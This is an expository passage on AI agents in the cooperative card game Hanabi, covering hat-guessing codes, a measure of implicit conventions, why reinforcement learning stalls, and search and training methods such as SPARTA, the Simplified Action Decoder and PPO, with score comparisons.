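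Her second partner sees the other three partners' hands and knows their numbers are 2, 0 and 7. He subtracts their total, 9, from 6 and gets −3, or 5 modulo 8, which means he should discard his second card. The other partners do the same calculation with the hands they can see and work out their own numbers, 2, 0 and 7, so all four get a recommendation from one token.

Recommendations can go out of date. Ana can advise two partners to play their red 2s, but once the first has done so, the second would misplay by following her advice. Under the strategy, players therefore follow advice to play only if at most one card has been played since the hint, and they are more cautious once the team has lost two lives. In a million simulated games, Cox and colleagues' program often lost two lives but never a third, and it averaged 23.00 points.

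Their more elaborate information strategy uses the same arithmetic to identify cards. For each hand, all the players use public information to pick the card most likely to be playable, and they divide its possible identities into eight groups. If a card has 16 possible identities and three are already useless, those three form one group, six others get a group each, and the remaining seven share the last. A single hint may identify the card exactly, and two hints always do unless the card is useless. This strategy averaged 24.68 points, compared with 24.87 for a version in which the players looked at their own cards.

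Bard and colleagues tested two programs built on these ideas. HatBot, which recommends actions, averaged 22.56 points with five players. WTFWThat, Jeff Wu's version of the information strategy, works for any team size. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* explains that Wu increased the number of possible messages by distinguishing three kinds of hint for each partner: a colour hint that points to the leftmost card, a rank hint that points to it, and any hint that does not. At least one hint of each kind is always legal. The table shows this minimum number of messages and how many bits each partner learns from one. One bit answers one yes-or-no question.

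| Players | Messages | Bits for each partner | Partners informed | WTFWThat average | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 1 | 19.45 | 0.28% |
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 2 | 24.20 | 49.1% |
| 4 | 9 | 3.2 | 3 | 24.83 | 87.2% |
| 5 | 12 | 3.6 | 4 | 24.89 | 91.5% |

Two players gain least because they have fewer hints to choose from and only one person reads each hint. Each additional partner increases the number of possible messages and benefits from every message. These gains more than make up for the smaller supply of hints in large teams.

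Programs with more ordinary conventions do better in pairs. SmartBot, which tracks what each player can deduce from public information, averaged 22.99 points with two players. FireFlower, which uses human-style conventions, averaged 22.56. With four players, FireFlower averaged 21.78, about three points less than WTFWThat.

Cox and colleagues think people could learn the recommendation strategy with a little practice, but that the information strategy is too complicated for people to use in a game. A larger drawback is that a newcomer has almost no chance of guessing either code. Ben could work out a finesse by asking what Ana was trying to achieve, but the hint "your last card is green" gives him no reason to add up numbers and divide by eight.

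### The convention gap

Final scores do not show how much of a team's success depends on signals beyond literal content. Fukushima and colleagues measure this more directly. For every card played, they calculate the literal failure probability and compare it with what happened. The convention gap is the average predicted probability minus the actual failure rate:

gap = mean literal failure probability − observed failure rate.

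If a team plays cards with an average literal risk of 30% and only 5% fail, the gap is 25 percentage points.

They prove that, over many games, the gap approaches zero under three conditions:

- every order of the deck is equally likely;
- the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal content they produce;
- the person playing the card uses only the record of the game and the cards in view.

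Under these conditions, the partner's actions are equally probable under every deck order that fits the record. By Bayes' rule, those orders are then equally likely, so the literal calculation is correct on average. A partner who picks one of Ben's cards at random and names its colour or rank meets the condition on choices, but one who picks at random from all the legal hints does not quite meet it, because the number of legal hints depends on Ben's hand. In simulations that met all three conditions, the gap over about 2.06 million plays was −0.01 points.

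If the deck is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some additional way.

#### People and rule-based programs

All the games in the study had two players. The games between people came from Hanab Live, the site where the H-Group plays. After removing unfinished games and suspected bots, the researchers had 425 games played by 155 people. They took 2,040 games between people and programs from an earlier experiment with 228 participants, and simulated 4,900 games among seven rule-based programs.

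| Who played the card | Plays | Mean literal risk | Failure rate | Gap (percentage points) | Plays with no literal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | 42.1% |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 | 35.1% |
| Rule-based programs together | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 | 81.7% |

The human pairs played cards with considerable literal risk, but these cards rarely failed. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the cards they chose. Most of the gap came from cards that exactly one hint had pointed to, which made up 65% of plays. These cards had a literal risk of 41.1% but failed only 5.5% of the time.

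The programs' gap is harder to interpret because four of the seven played only cards that were certain to fit, which makes their gap exactly zero no matter what their partners' hints convey. A near-zero gap therefore does not show that the programs' hints were uninformative.

People's results with AI partners depended strongly on which of three programs they played with. Intentional chooses hints to prompt particular actions from the person, and Full also interprets the person's hints as prompts for its own actions. Outer does neither. The literal risk of the cards people played was similar with all three, between 38% and 41%. But the cards failed 14.4% of the time with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer, so the failure rates were 24.1, 20.2 and 6.2 points below the literal risk. This gap was also larger with Full and Intentional than with Outer when the same people were compared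 across partners, so the difference was not just due to which people got which partner.

Two participants made 53% of the human plays in these games. Weighting every participant equally reduced the overall gap only slightly, from +16.4 to +14.6 points.

People with AI partners did worst when they played cards that no hint had pointed to. These plays failed 84.3% of the time, more than the 72.2% that the literal calculation predicted. In human pairs, they failed 22.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 68.5%. This may be because people read meaning into actions that the programs had chosen for other reasons, but the gap alone cannot establish that.

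#### Agents trained to interpret more

The researchers also tested five levels of agents trained with Off-Belief Learning. The first-level agent learns to interpret past actions almost literally, and each higher-level agent interprets them as if the agent one level below had taken them. Each agent played 1,000 games with itself.

| Level | Mean literal risk | Failure rate | Gap (percentage points) |
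|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The higher levels played cards that looked riskier, yet failed less often than level 1, as one would expect if they were inferring more from their partners' choices.

Players with a larger gap can still score lower. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), the human pairs had a larger gap than level 5 but averaged 18.52 points, compared with level 5's 24.16. The gap also doesn't measure how much information the choices carried, because it counts only cards that someone decided to play, and positive and negative values can cancel. When level 1 played with level 5 from the first seat, its overall gap was about zero, but its gap on cards that no hint had pointed to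 was −19.5 points.

A positive gap also does not prove that two players share an elaborate convention. In one simulation, a program that simply played whatever card its partner pointed to reached a gap of +15.5 points, because the partner pointed to playable cards.

The human figures probably overstate what casual players do, since the Hanab Live community teaches a published system. The logs also don't show whether some players chatted or picked up clues from how long a partner took to move. Fukushima and Puphal found a similar gap of +27.6 points in a separate set of 1,858 human games, but those games came from the same site and were skewed towards high scores.

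#### Which conventions produce the gap

For level 5, Fukushima and Puphal traced 75% of the gap to the agents' habit of playing a card immediately after their partner names its colour. A colour hint doesn't reveal the card's rank, and these cards had a literal risk of 41.1%, but only 0.8% failed. The agents had apparently learned that naming a colour means "play this".

To test how much the habit mattered, the researchers blocked it and made the agents take their next-best action. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents often played the same cards a turn later, so the hint kept its meaning despite the delay. When the researchers forbade the agents from ever playing a card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points.

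Conventions can also substitute for one another. The researchers identified the eight situations that contributed most to level 5's gap and blocked them one at a time. The losses added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together caused a loss of 1.84 points, because the agents could no longer switch to another way of using the same information. The agents had no chance to retrain, so the losses might shrink if they could adapt.

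When responding to a fresh colour hint, people and level 5 both had gaps of about 40 points. They differed most clearly in plays that resembled a finesse. With two players, the same person holds both the hinted card and the card to play first. After a colour hint to another card, the gap was +61.3 points for people and +13.7 for level 5. In the most striking cases, 193 plays of cards that had never received a hint, 69.6% should have failed going by the hints' literal content, but only 5.7% did.

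Level 5 hardly ever attempted such plays. Only 0.28% of its plays came right after a colour hint to a different card, compared with 2.64% of people's plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may be responsible. Each level interprets a hint according to how the level below would have used it, so if that level never hints at one card to get another played, the next level is unlikely to learn to interpret hints that way.

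## Why do standard reinforcement learning methods get stuck?

Standard reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, which is a poor way to develop conventions because the result of trying a new signal depends on a partner who has not yet learned to read it. In the first large experiments, in 2019, standard agents mostly scored below hand-written programs, but later work traced much of the gap to how the agents were built and trained.

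### A new signal needs both players

Suppose Ana sees a card that Ben cannot see. The card is equally likely to be red or blue, and Ana can send Ben one of two signals, X or Y. The pair gets 1 point if Ben guesses the colour correctly, 0 if he guesses wrong, and 0.6 if he declines to guess. The table shows their average reward.

| | Ben ignores the signal and declines | Ben guesses red after X and blue after Y |
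|---|---|---|
| **Ana signals at random** | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Ana sends X for red and Y for blue** | 0.6 | 1 |

If they start in the top left, neither can gain by changing alone. Ben would lose by trusting random signals, and Ana's signals make no difference while he ignores them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. The pair can raise its reward from 0.6 to 1 only if both players change.

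Learning in small steps does not necessarily help. Let *s* be the probability that Ana sends the signal that matches the card, and *r* the probability that Ben follows it instead of declining. Their average reward is

0.6 + *r*(*s* − 0.6).

When Ana signals at random, *s* is 0.5, so Ben does better by lowering *r*. Ana does better by raising *s*, but her benefit is proportional to *r*, so she learns more slowly as Ben stops listening. If both follow the slope of this formula at the same rate, they reach the code only if Ben starts with *r* above 0.1. Otherwise he stops listening before she becomes reliable enough. Two runs of the same program can therefore end at 0.6 or at 1, depending on their starting values.

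Hints in Hanabi are useful from the start because they have literal content. Even if Ana chooses a hint at random and points out Ben's 1s, he learns which of his cards are 1s and can benefit from playing them. Standard methods get stuck when learning the extra meanings that players could add to hints, such as using a colour hint to signal that the newest card is playable.

*Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020) tested a larger version of the signalling problem. One player sees a number and sends a fixed count of yes-or-no signals, and the other player must name the number. Any code that gives each number its own sequence of signals earns a perfect average of 1. With three signals and eight possible numbers, a standard learning method averaged 0.60. With seven signals and 128 numbers, it averaged 0.02, barely better than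 guessing. A search that changed both players' policies together averaged 1.00 at every sequence length tested.

The standard method can get stuck with a partial code. For example, two numbers might share one sequence while another goes unused. The sender gains nothing by switching to the unused sequence because the receiver does not know what it means, and the receiver gains nothing by learning a meaning for it because the sender never uses it.

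Sokota and colleagues found similar failures in a trading game. Two players each receive one of 12 items, take turns making one of 12 announcements, and then privately request a trade. They score 1 if both requests match the items they hold, and 0 otherwise. Without coordination they can average only 1/144, but a shared code guarantees success. Five standard methods each had 32 runs of 24 hours, and none found a perfect code in any run.

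### One trial cannot test a convention

Even when a partner is listening, an agent can misjudge a new use of a signal. Suppose Ben has learned to play his newest card whenever Ana names red. His newest card is now a 5 that he might discard, and Ana tries naming red to warn him not to discard it. Ben plays the 5 and the team loses a life, so the learning method counts naming red as a mistake.

The hint was a mistake under the current convention, but the team might do better if red meant "keep your newest card" and yellow meant "play your newest card". To find out, Ana would have to change her hints in many positions, and Ben would have to change his responses. Bard and colleagues point out that exploring one action at a time ignores these wider effects and can therefore misjudge a signal's value.

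A trial can also make a bad change look harmless. Suppose Ana names green to warn Ben to keep his newest card, then starts naming green whenever she has nothing better to do. Each needless warning only makes Ben keep a card he could have discarded. But if she does it often, he can no longer infer from the hint that the card is important, and he learns to ignore the real warnings.

### Exploration makes actions harder to interpret

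Q-learning agents estimate the future reward of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. They sometimes take a random action instead to discover better options, but their partners cannot tell which actions were random.

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how this affects a partner's inferences. If an agent explores with probability ε and chooses evenly among *n* actions when it does, the probability of action *a* given hand *h* is

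P(*a* | *h*) = (1 − ε) + ε/*n* if *a* is the greedy action for *h*, and ε/*n* otherwise.

Hands that a hint would otherwise rule out therefore keep some probability.

Suppose Ana's greedy policy gives a particular hint in one kind of situation only, and there are 20 possible actions. Bayes' rule gives the probability that Ben really is in that situation when he receives the hint:

| Chance that Ana explores | Situation that arises 30% of the time | Situation that arises 1% of the time |
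|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 99% | 65% |
| 50% | 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 30% | 1% |

Moderate exploration leaves common signals usable but quickly makes rare ones unreliable. This is a problem for special moves such as the finesse, which make sense only in unusual positions. If Ben often loses a life by trusting a rare signal during training, he will learn to ignore it.

If agents explored less, their signals would be clearer, but they would have fewer chances to find new ones. Foerster and colleagues describe the same conflict in methods that adjust action probabilities directly. Agents trained this way must vary their behaviour to learn, which makes it harder for them to communicate through predictable actions.

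Hu and Foerster tested the effect in a small two-player game in which each player holds one of two cards. The first player's action can reveal their card to the second. The pair can always get 8 points without communicating, or 10 with a good code. Ordinary Q-learning averaged about 9.5. When the second player could also see the first player's greedy action during training, the average rose to 9.97.

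In Hanabi, making signals clearer during training raised the average score of an already strong learning method from 21.18 to 22.06 with five players, but only from 23.83 to 23.87 with two. Unclear signals therefore cannot explain most of the low two-player scores from 2019.

### The partner keeps changing, and rewards come late

Ana's best hint depends on how Ben will respond, and Ben's policy changes during training. An action that worked well earlier in training may fail later because he interprets it differently. This is called the moving-target problem, or nonstationarity. It is especially bad for methods that store old games and learn from them repeatedly, since those games show how a partner used to respond.

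A change in Ana's policy also changes what Ben should infer from her hints. Tian and colleagues explain that when information is hidden, the value of what a player sees depends on how the others acted earlier as well as on what they do next.

Training one player at a time would keep the partner's strategy fixed, but it can leave the pair in an equilibrium like the one with X and Y. Training both together lets them change strategies jointly, but each player then has to learn from a partner whose strategy keeps changing.

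The reward also gives little information about which action earned it. A hint scores no points itself. If Ana warns Ben to keep a 5, he may not play it until 40 turns later, after many other decisions by both players, and the whole team then receives the same point. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit is called the credit-assignment problem.

Many methods also give later rewards less weight. Bard and colleagues' Rainbow agent used a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, so a point 40 turns away counted for about 0.67 points (0.99^40). Hu and Foerster used 0.999, so the same point counted for about 0.96.

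Some mistakes hardly affect the average score. David Wu, who wrote the FireFlower program, reviewed games by Foerster and colleagues' learning agent and noticed small errors near the end. In one nearly won game, a player gave a misleading hint and its partner discarded a useful 4. Another copy remained, so the discard could prevent a perfect score only if that copy was the last of the ten cards left in the deck, a one-in-ten chance. Wu suggested that such average losses might be too small to push the agent to improve its endgame.

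### Most early games score zero

Under strict scoring, an untrained agent gets almost no reward to learn from. Suppose a two-player team acts at random and plays as often as it discards, and each card it plays has a 30% chance of fitting, as at the start of the game. The team would play or discard 40 cards with no more than two misplays in only about one in 120,000 games. In nearly every other game, the third misplay would cancel all its points.

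An agent scores 0 if it plays recklessly and loses all its lives, but it also scores 0 if it never plays a card. It has to learn to avoid reckless plays before it can discover that careful ones are worthwhile.

Grooten and colleagues observed this in their simplified game, where players can see their own cards. Their agents soon learned to play slightly more than five cards successfully, probably because five different 1s can go straight onto the table, but they still lost all their lives and scored 0. After about 50 million turns, agents trained with a basic method called vanilla policy gradient were mostly discarding instead of playing, even though the researchers had added small rewards to encourage plays. These agents later started playing again and reached high scores.

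These agents did not need hints, so the zero-score problem arises even when agents don't have to invent conventions. Training with lenient scoring can reduce the problem. Foerster and colleagues trained their more specialised agent this way, and it still averaged 23.92 points when tested under strict scoring.

### The 2019 experiments

Bard and colleagues tested two standard kinds of learning agent. One of them, Rainbow, combines several improvements to neural-network Q-learning. It trained for 100 million turns, which took about seven days on one graphics processor. It could use only the last action and the environment's standard record of past hints.

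The other agent, ACHA, used an actor-critic method, which adjusts action probabilities while learning to predict future rewards. Its recurrent network could carry information from one turn to the next. ACHA trained for 20 billion turns in populations of 30 to 50 agents, with weaker agents copying stronger ones. The researchers estimated that a population of 30 used 100 years of processor time, which they thought was probably too high.

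"The Hanabi Challenge" compared the agents with two hand-written programs, SmartBot and FireFlower. SmartBot uses its record of public information to work out what its partners can infer. For example, it may realise that a card is safe to play before its partner knows that it has realised this, so the partner doesn't have to give it a hint. SmartBot assumes that every partner follows the same rules as it does.

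FireFlower's human-style hints usually mean "play this card", with newer cards first, but a hint about the oldest unprotected card often means "keep it". FireFlower evaluates each possible move and its partner's likely responses, then chooses the move with the best expected result. Wu designed it to win perfect games rather than to maximise its average score.

The table gives the average score under strict scoring, with the percentage of perfect games in brackets. The figures for the learning agents come from their best runs.

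| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 23.12 (13.8%) | 22.19 (2.1%) | 20.25 (under 0.01%) |
| FireFlower | 22.56 (52.6%) | 21.05 (40.2%) | 21.78 (26.5%) | not tested |
| Rainbow | 20.64 (2.5%) | 18.71 (0.2%) | 18.00 (0%) | 15.26 (0%) |
| ACHA | 22.73 (15.1%) | 20.24 (1.1%) | 21.57 (2.4%) | 16.80 (0%) |

ACHA scored close to SmartBot with two players and close to FireFlower with four, but it won far fewer perfect games than FireFlower. Both learning agents scored lowest with five players, even though five-player teams using hat codes had already averaged nearly 25.

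The best runs also did not show how often ACHA got stuck. When the researchers stopped the agents from copying one another and ran 50 separate two-player trials with the same settings, about a third stalled below 15 points, and more training did not seem to help them.

Even successful runs learned different conventions. In one ACHA agent, a colour hint often signalled the partner to discard its fourth card, which the partner did 37–45% of the time, depending on the colour. In another agent with a similar score, the hint's colour indicated which card to play. When Bard and colleagues teamed up separately trained agents, most scored far below their self-play results.

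Rainbow's runs were much more alike than ACHA's. Its agents relied mainly on rank hints, which usually meant the newest card was playable, and they hinted colours a quarter to a third as often as ACHA's did. Bard and colleagues suspected Rainbow's short memory limited the conventions it could learn. They also thought the early games, which nearly all scored 0, might have given every run the same starting estimates. Rainbow had little time to explore other conventions, since its rate of random actions fell to zero over the first 1,000 training steps.

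### How much of the difficulty came from the game?

Later results show that a standard method could do much better without a new way of inventing signals. Hu and Foerster trained a simple Q-learning agent to compare with their own method. Its best runs averaged 23.97 points with two players, 23.69 with three, 22.76 with four and 21.29 with five, which was higher than Rainbow, ACHA and SmartBot scored at every team size.

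Unlike Rainbow, the baseline had a recurrent network, gave more weight to distant rewards, learned from 6,400 parallel games with different rates of exploration, and trained on billions of turns. With so many differences, the comparison does not show which change mattered most. But ACHA also had a recurrent network and 20 billion turns of experience, so neither memory nor a large amount of training was enough by itself.

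The baseline was also more consistent than ACHA. Across 13 two-player runs, the standard error of the average score was 0.04, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 points between runs, so none could have stalled below 15. Learning Hanabi from scratch therefore does not inevitably lead to the frequent failures seen with ACHA.

Results with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change a policy, also depended on the setup. In Grooten and colleagues' simplified game, PPO levelled off at about 20 points, while vanilla policy gradient reached 23.7. The researchers suspected that PPO's limits on updates were hindering its learning, but they had tried only a few settings. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that PPO matched or beat strong Q-learning methods in nearly every test on the full game, with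 at most 10 billion turns of training.

During training, one version of PPO gave every player's cards to the part of the network that predicts future rewards, while the part that chose actions received only what a player would see. This made little difference with two players but helped more as teams grew, which suggests that judging actions from one player's view is a bigger problem in larger teams.

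Large teams remained difficult for the improved methods. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that the specialised agents that followed scored about 24 points with two players but substantially less in larger groups. The cards and rules do not explain the decline, because hat codes do better with more players. Hu and Foerster suggest that their agents fell short because they never deliberately explored different conventions. A hat code is especially hard to find by changing one action at a time, because in a five-player game, a player who starts using it alone will only confuse the other four.

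## How did self-play agents reach nearly perfect scores?

Between 2018 and 2021, the best two-player average under strict scoring rose from about 23 points to 24.66. Some of the new methods changed training so that partners could interpret each other's experiments. Others left the trained agents unchanged and added calculation during the game. By 2025, a standard learning method that did neither had come within 0.15 points of the record.

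### Experimenting in public

Foerster and colleagues' Bayesian Action Decoder removed the conflict between exploring and sending clear signals. It uses the imaginary coordinator described earlier. On each turn, the coordinator picks a prescription, which assigns an action to every hand the partner might hold. The program explores by trying different prescriptions instead of different single actions. Because the players share a random seed before the game, both compute the same prescription, so Ben can interpret Ana's action even when the prescription is unusual.

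There are far too many prescriptions to list, so the program never writes one out in full. A neural network takes the public belief, the state of the table and one possible hand, and gives a probability for each action. The program then uses the shared seed to choose one action according to these probabilities. It does this only for the hand Ana sees and for a sample of the other possible hands.

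The program also has to approximate the public belief, because a two-player game can start with about 6.2 × 10^13 different pairs of hands. It uses a factorised belief, which stores separate probabilities for each card. This takes about 250 numbers, for ten cards with 25 possible identities each.

After Ana acts, the program draws 3,000 hands from the current belief and checks which would have led to her action. Suppose Ben's newest card must be a blue 1 or a blue 3. Three blue 1s and two blue 3s remain unseen, so the chance of a blue 1 is 60%. Ana then names red, which points to a different card. If the prescription has her name red for 90% of the sampled hands with the blue 1 and 10% of those with the blue 3, the weights become 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the chance of a blue 1 rises to 93%. The program then adjusts the probabilities for the other cards, since one fewer blue 1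 is probably available for them.

Storing each card's probabilities separately loses some information. If Ana's action shows that exactly one of two cards is playable, the program can record a 50% chance for each, but not that if one is playable, the other isn't.

With two players, the agent averaged 23.92 points under strict scoring, the best result at the time. It averaged 24.17 under lenient scoring, which it had trained for. It got a perfect score in about 58.6% of its games. Its public belief was about 40% less uncertain than one based only on card counts and the literal content of hints. In one easily spotted convention, the agent played its newest card more than 80% of the time after a partner named red or yellow. It also sometimes signaled to its partner by trying to play a card that did not fit.

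The belief update accounts for only part of the high score. Foerster and colleagues also trained a recurrent network that received careful card counts but no inferences from the partner's choices. Under lenient scoring, this network averaged 23.92, compared with 23.09 for the hand-written SmartBot. Adding the Bayesian update raised the network's average by about a quarter of a point.

Gaining that quarter-point took a lot of work and computation. The programmers had to build the rules of Hanabi into the belief update, the program had to sample thousands of hands every turn, and the training used a population of agents. The approximations can also make the method miss good policies. Sokota and colleagues report that it cannot solve one of the six tiny games on which they tested their own algorithm.

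### Showing the partner the intended action

Hu and Foerster found a much simpler way to keep signals clear, called the Simplified Action Decoder. During training, each agent chooses two actions on its turn. The first is the greedy action, which it currently rates highest. The second may be random, and only this one takes effect in the game. The partner's network receives both, so Ben can learn what Ana's greedy action implies about his cards even when she plays a different one.

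The agents don't need this extra information after training. They stop exploring, so their intended and actual actions are the same, and the program puts the actual action into both inputs. But the method requires a trainer who controls all the agents and can pass information between them during training.

A recurrent network replaces the explicit public belief and learns what to remember. The best agents averaged 24.08 points with two players, 23.93 with three, 23.81 with four and 23.01 with five. The two-player agent was also trained to predict hidden properties of the game from what it had seen. This extra task helped with two players but hurt larger teams. With four players, it cut the average share of perfect games from 29% to 21%.

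In the earlier comparison of training runs, seeing the intended action helped little with two players, not at all with three, and more with five. The method's main benefit over the Bayesian Action Decoder was that it needed less computation. Each run took 72 hours on one machine with 40 processor cores and two graphics processors, and the agents for three to five players were still improving when training ended.

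The two-player agent had a higher average score than the Bayesian Action Decoder but achieved perfect scores in slightly fewer games, 56.1% against 58.6%. Hu and Foerster suggest that this may be because the older agent had trained under lenient scoring.

### Searching during the game

A trained network handles every position with the same learned weights, and training may never correct its small mistakes in rare positions. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by having agents search for better moves during play. Its method, SPARTA, starts with a blueprint, a policy that all the players know and have agreed to follow. In the simplest version, only one player, say Ana, may depart from it.

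1. Ana keeps a list of every hand she might hold. When Ben acts, she removes the hands for which the blueprint would have made him do something else.
2. On her turn, she samples hands from the list and simulates each legal action. In the simulations, both players follow the blueprint for the rest of the game.
3. She compares the average scores and leaves the blueprint only if another action beats the blueprint's choice by more than 0.05 points.

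After simulating each action at least 100 times, the program stops testing actions that look clearly worse than the best one. Together with the 0.05 threshold, this reduces the number of simulations about tenfold.

#### Why search should not lower the score

With perfectly accurate simulations, this procedure could never do worse on average than the blueprint. On her last turn, Ana picks an action at least as good as the blueprint's. On the turn before, her simulations assume that she will follow the blueprint afterwards, but she will actually search again and do at least as well as they predict. The same argument applies to every earlier turn.

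Real simulations contain sampling errors. Lerer and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

2*T*Δ|*A*| / √*N*,

where *T* is the maximum number of turns, Δ is the range of possible scores, |*A*| is the number of actions and *N* is the number of simulations per move. The loss therefore shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. At practical values of *N*, however, the formula promises very little. With 89 turns, a range of 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 simulations, it allows a loss of 890 points in a game with a maximum of 25. The better evidence that search helps comes from the experiments, in which it raised the score of every blueprint tested.

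#### Why two searchers are harder than one

If Ana and Ben both search without allowing for each other's searches, they can draw false conclusions. Ben rules out any hand that would have led Ana's blueprint to a different move from the one she made. But her search may have led her to depart from the blueprint, so he may rule out the hand he actually holds.

Ben could avoid this by repeating Ana's search with the same random seed. But her search used the cards she could see, including Ben's hand, which he can't see. So he has to repeat the search for every hand he might hold, and early in a two-player game there can be nearly 10 million. Ana has to run the same searches to know what Ben will conclude from her action.

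Lerer and colleagues make this manageable by setting a limit on the number of hands and letting players postpone the calculation. Suppose Ana searches on the first turn and gives a hint that reduces Ben's possible hands from 10 million to 100,000. If later events bring the number below the limit, both players work through the remaining hands, and Ben can start searching too. Until then, Ben follows the blueprint and only Ana searches, so at least one player can always use the method.

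Search takes far more computation when both players do it. With SmartBot as the blueprint, games in which only one player searched, on half the turns, averaged 24.21 points and used about 150,000 simulations each. When both players searched, with a limit of 10,000 hands, they could search on 86% of turns and averaged 24.48 points, but needed about 180 million simulations per game.

The table shows two-player averages, with the share of perfect games in brackets. The limit for search by both players was 2,000 hands. Lerer and colleagues trained the Q-learning blueprint agent themselves.

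| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| Q-learning | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

Search greatly reduced the differences between blueprints. SmartBot scored 1.09 points below the Simplified Action Decoder without search but only 0.15 below when both used search, even though its hand-written conventions had not changed. This suggests that much of SmartBot's original deficit came from poor choices in particular positions.

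Lerer and colleagues found no reliable statistics on top human play. Experienced players told them that the best pairs might get perfect scores in 60–70% of games when aiming for them, below the 75.5% in the table. But the H-Group player mentioned earlier reported 80–83% for the strongest players, so it is unclear whether the agents outplayed the best people.

The researchers also tried to store the benefit of search in a network by training it to imitate SmartBot with search by one player. The network averaged 23.32 points without searching, so it kept about a quarter of the improvement that search had given SmartBot. When they applied search to the network, the average reached 24.37, slightly above the 24.21 for SmartBot with the same kind of search.

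#### Moves that need both players to change

SPARTA improves how players use the blueprint's conventions, but it can't easily add new ones. In her simulations, Ana assumes that Ben will follow the blueprint. If the blueprint contains no finesse, the simulated Ben never plays the missing card, and Ana's hint looks like a mistake. Sokota and colleagues note that the method fails even in some small games.

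IMPROVISED, the planning algorithm that produced the first finesses, searches for pairs of actions. Hu and colleagues used it on one turn in each of 200 games, in positions suited to a finesse, and followed the blueprint on every other turn. The average score rose from 17.52 to 18.36 with one version of the algorithm and to 18.58 with another. Missing a finesse can therefore lower the score by about a point, but because the positions were chosen for this purpose, the result is weak evidence about the average game.

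### Faster and deeper searches

SPARTA's list of possible hands grows quickly with the number of cards. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with a network that predicts a player's hand one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest. It also stopped each simulation after 16 turns and used the blueprint's estimate of the remaining score.

Starting from a blueprint that averaged 24.08, the learned method reached 24.48 in 47 seconds per game. SPARTA with one searcher reached 24.52 in 215 seconds. With six cards per hand, the learned method took 42 seconds per game and SPARTA took 1,747. With seven cards, SPARTA ran out of memory, but the learned method still worked.

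The same researchers then trained a larger blueprint for 72 hours. It averaged 24.42 without search, 24.62 with the learned belief and 24.66 with SPARTA, which remains the highest published two-player average. The learned belief achieved 83% of SPARTA's improvement over this blueprint and took 69 seconds per game, compared with 364 for SPARTA.

The belief network is accurate only when the partner follows the blueprint, because it learned from blueprint play. When both players searched with it independently, the average score fell from 24.48 to 24.34. Even when only one player searches, the game can reach positions that are rare in blueprint play and therefore in the network's training data.

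*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* describes a search that can change both players' actions. During the game, the program briefly retrains the blueprint on simulated games that start from the current public position. If the new policy does better in tests, both players use it for their next moves. The search can therefore find a hint for Ana that works only if Ben changes his response. In principle, each player could run the retraining separately, using only public information, but in the experiments the program ran it once for both players.

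This search raised a two-player blueprint from 24.23 to 24.62, while SPARTA with both players searching reached 24.61. The scores are too close to separate the methods. A harder version with only two information tokens showed a clearer difference:

| Method | Average with two tokens | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 22.99 | 17.5% |
| SPARTA, both players | 23.67 | 26.9% |
| Retraining, both players | 23.76 | 31.0% |

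Coordinated changes seem to matter more when hints are scarce. But the retraining took about 180 seconds per move, compared with four seconds for SPARTA with one searcher.

### A standard method catches up

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an agent without any special mechanism for interpreting its partner. The agent plays a batch of games with its current policy while learning to predict the remaining score. PPO then makes an action more likely in similar situations if it led to a better result than predicted, and less likely if it led to a worse one. The agent repeats the process with the updated policy.

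PPO also limits how far one batch of games can change the policy. With a typical limit of 20%, raising an action's probability from 10% to 12% can improve the training objective, but raising it further adds nothing. Updates can still exceed the limit, but it makes an agent less likely to abandon a useful habit because of a few unlucky games and gives partners more time to adjust to each other.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* showed in 2021 that PPO could compete with the Simplified Action Decoder without seeing partners' intended actions. Forkel and colleagues later obtained higher scores with independent PPO, in which each player judges positions only from its own view. They used a network with memory and a low entropy coefficient of 0.01, which sets the weight of a bonus for keeping action probabilities spread out. After training, the agents always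 took their most probable action.

The table compares these agents with the best ones from Hu and Foerster's experiments, including their simpler baselines. The PPO scores are averages over four training runs, or five for the largest team, while the other columns show the best run's score.

| Players | Hu and Foerster's best agent | Same agent with one player searching | Independent PPO, no search |
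|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.51 |
| 3 | 23.99 | 24.61 | 24.76 |
| 4 | 23.81 | 24.49 | 24.59 |
| 5 | 23.01 | 23.91 | 24.09 |

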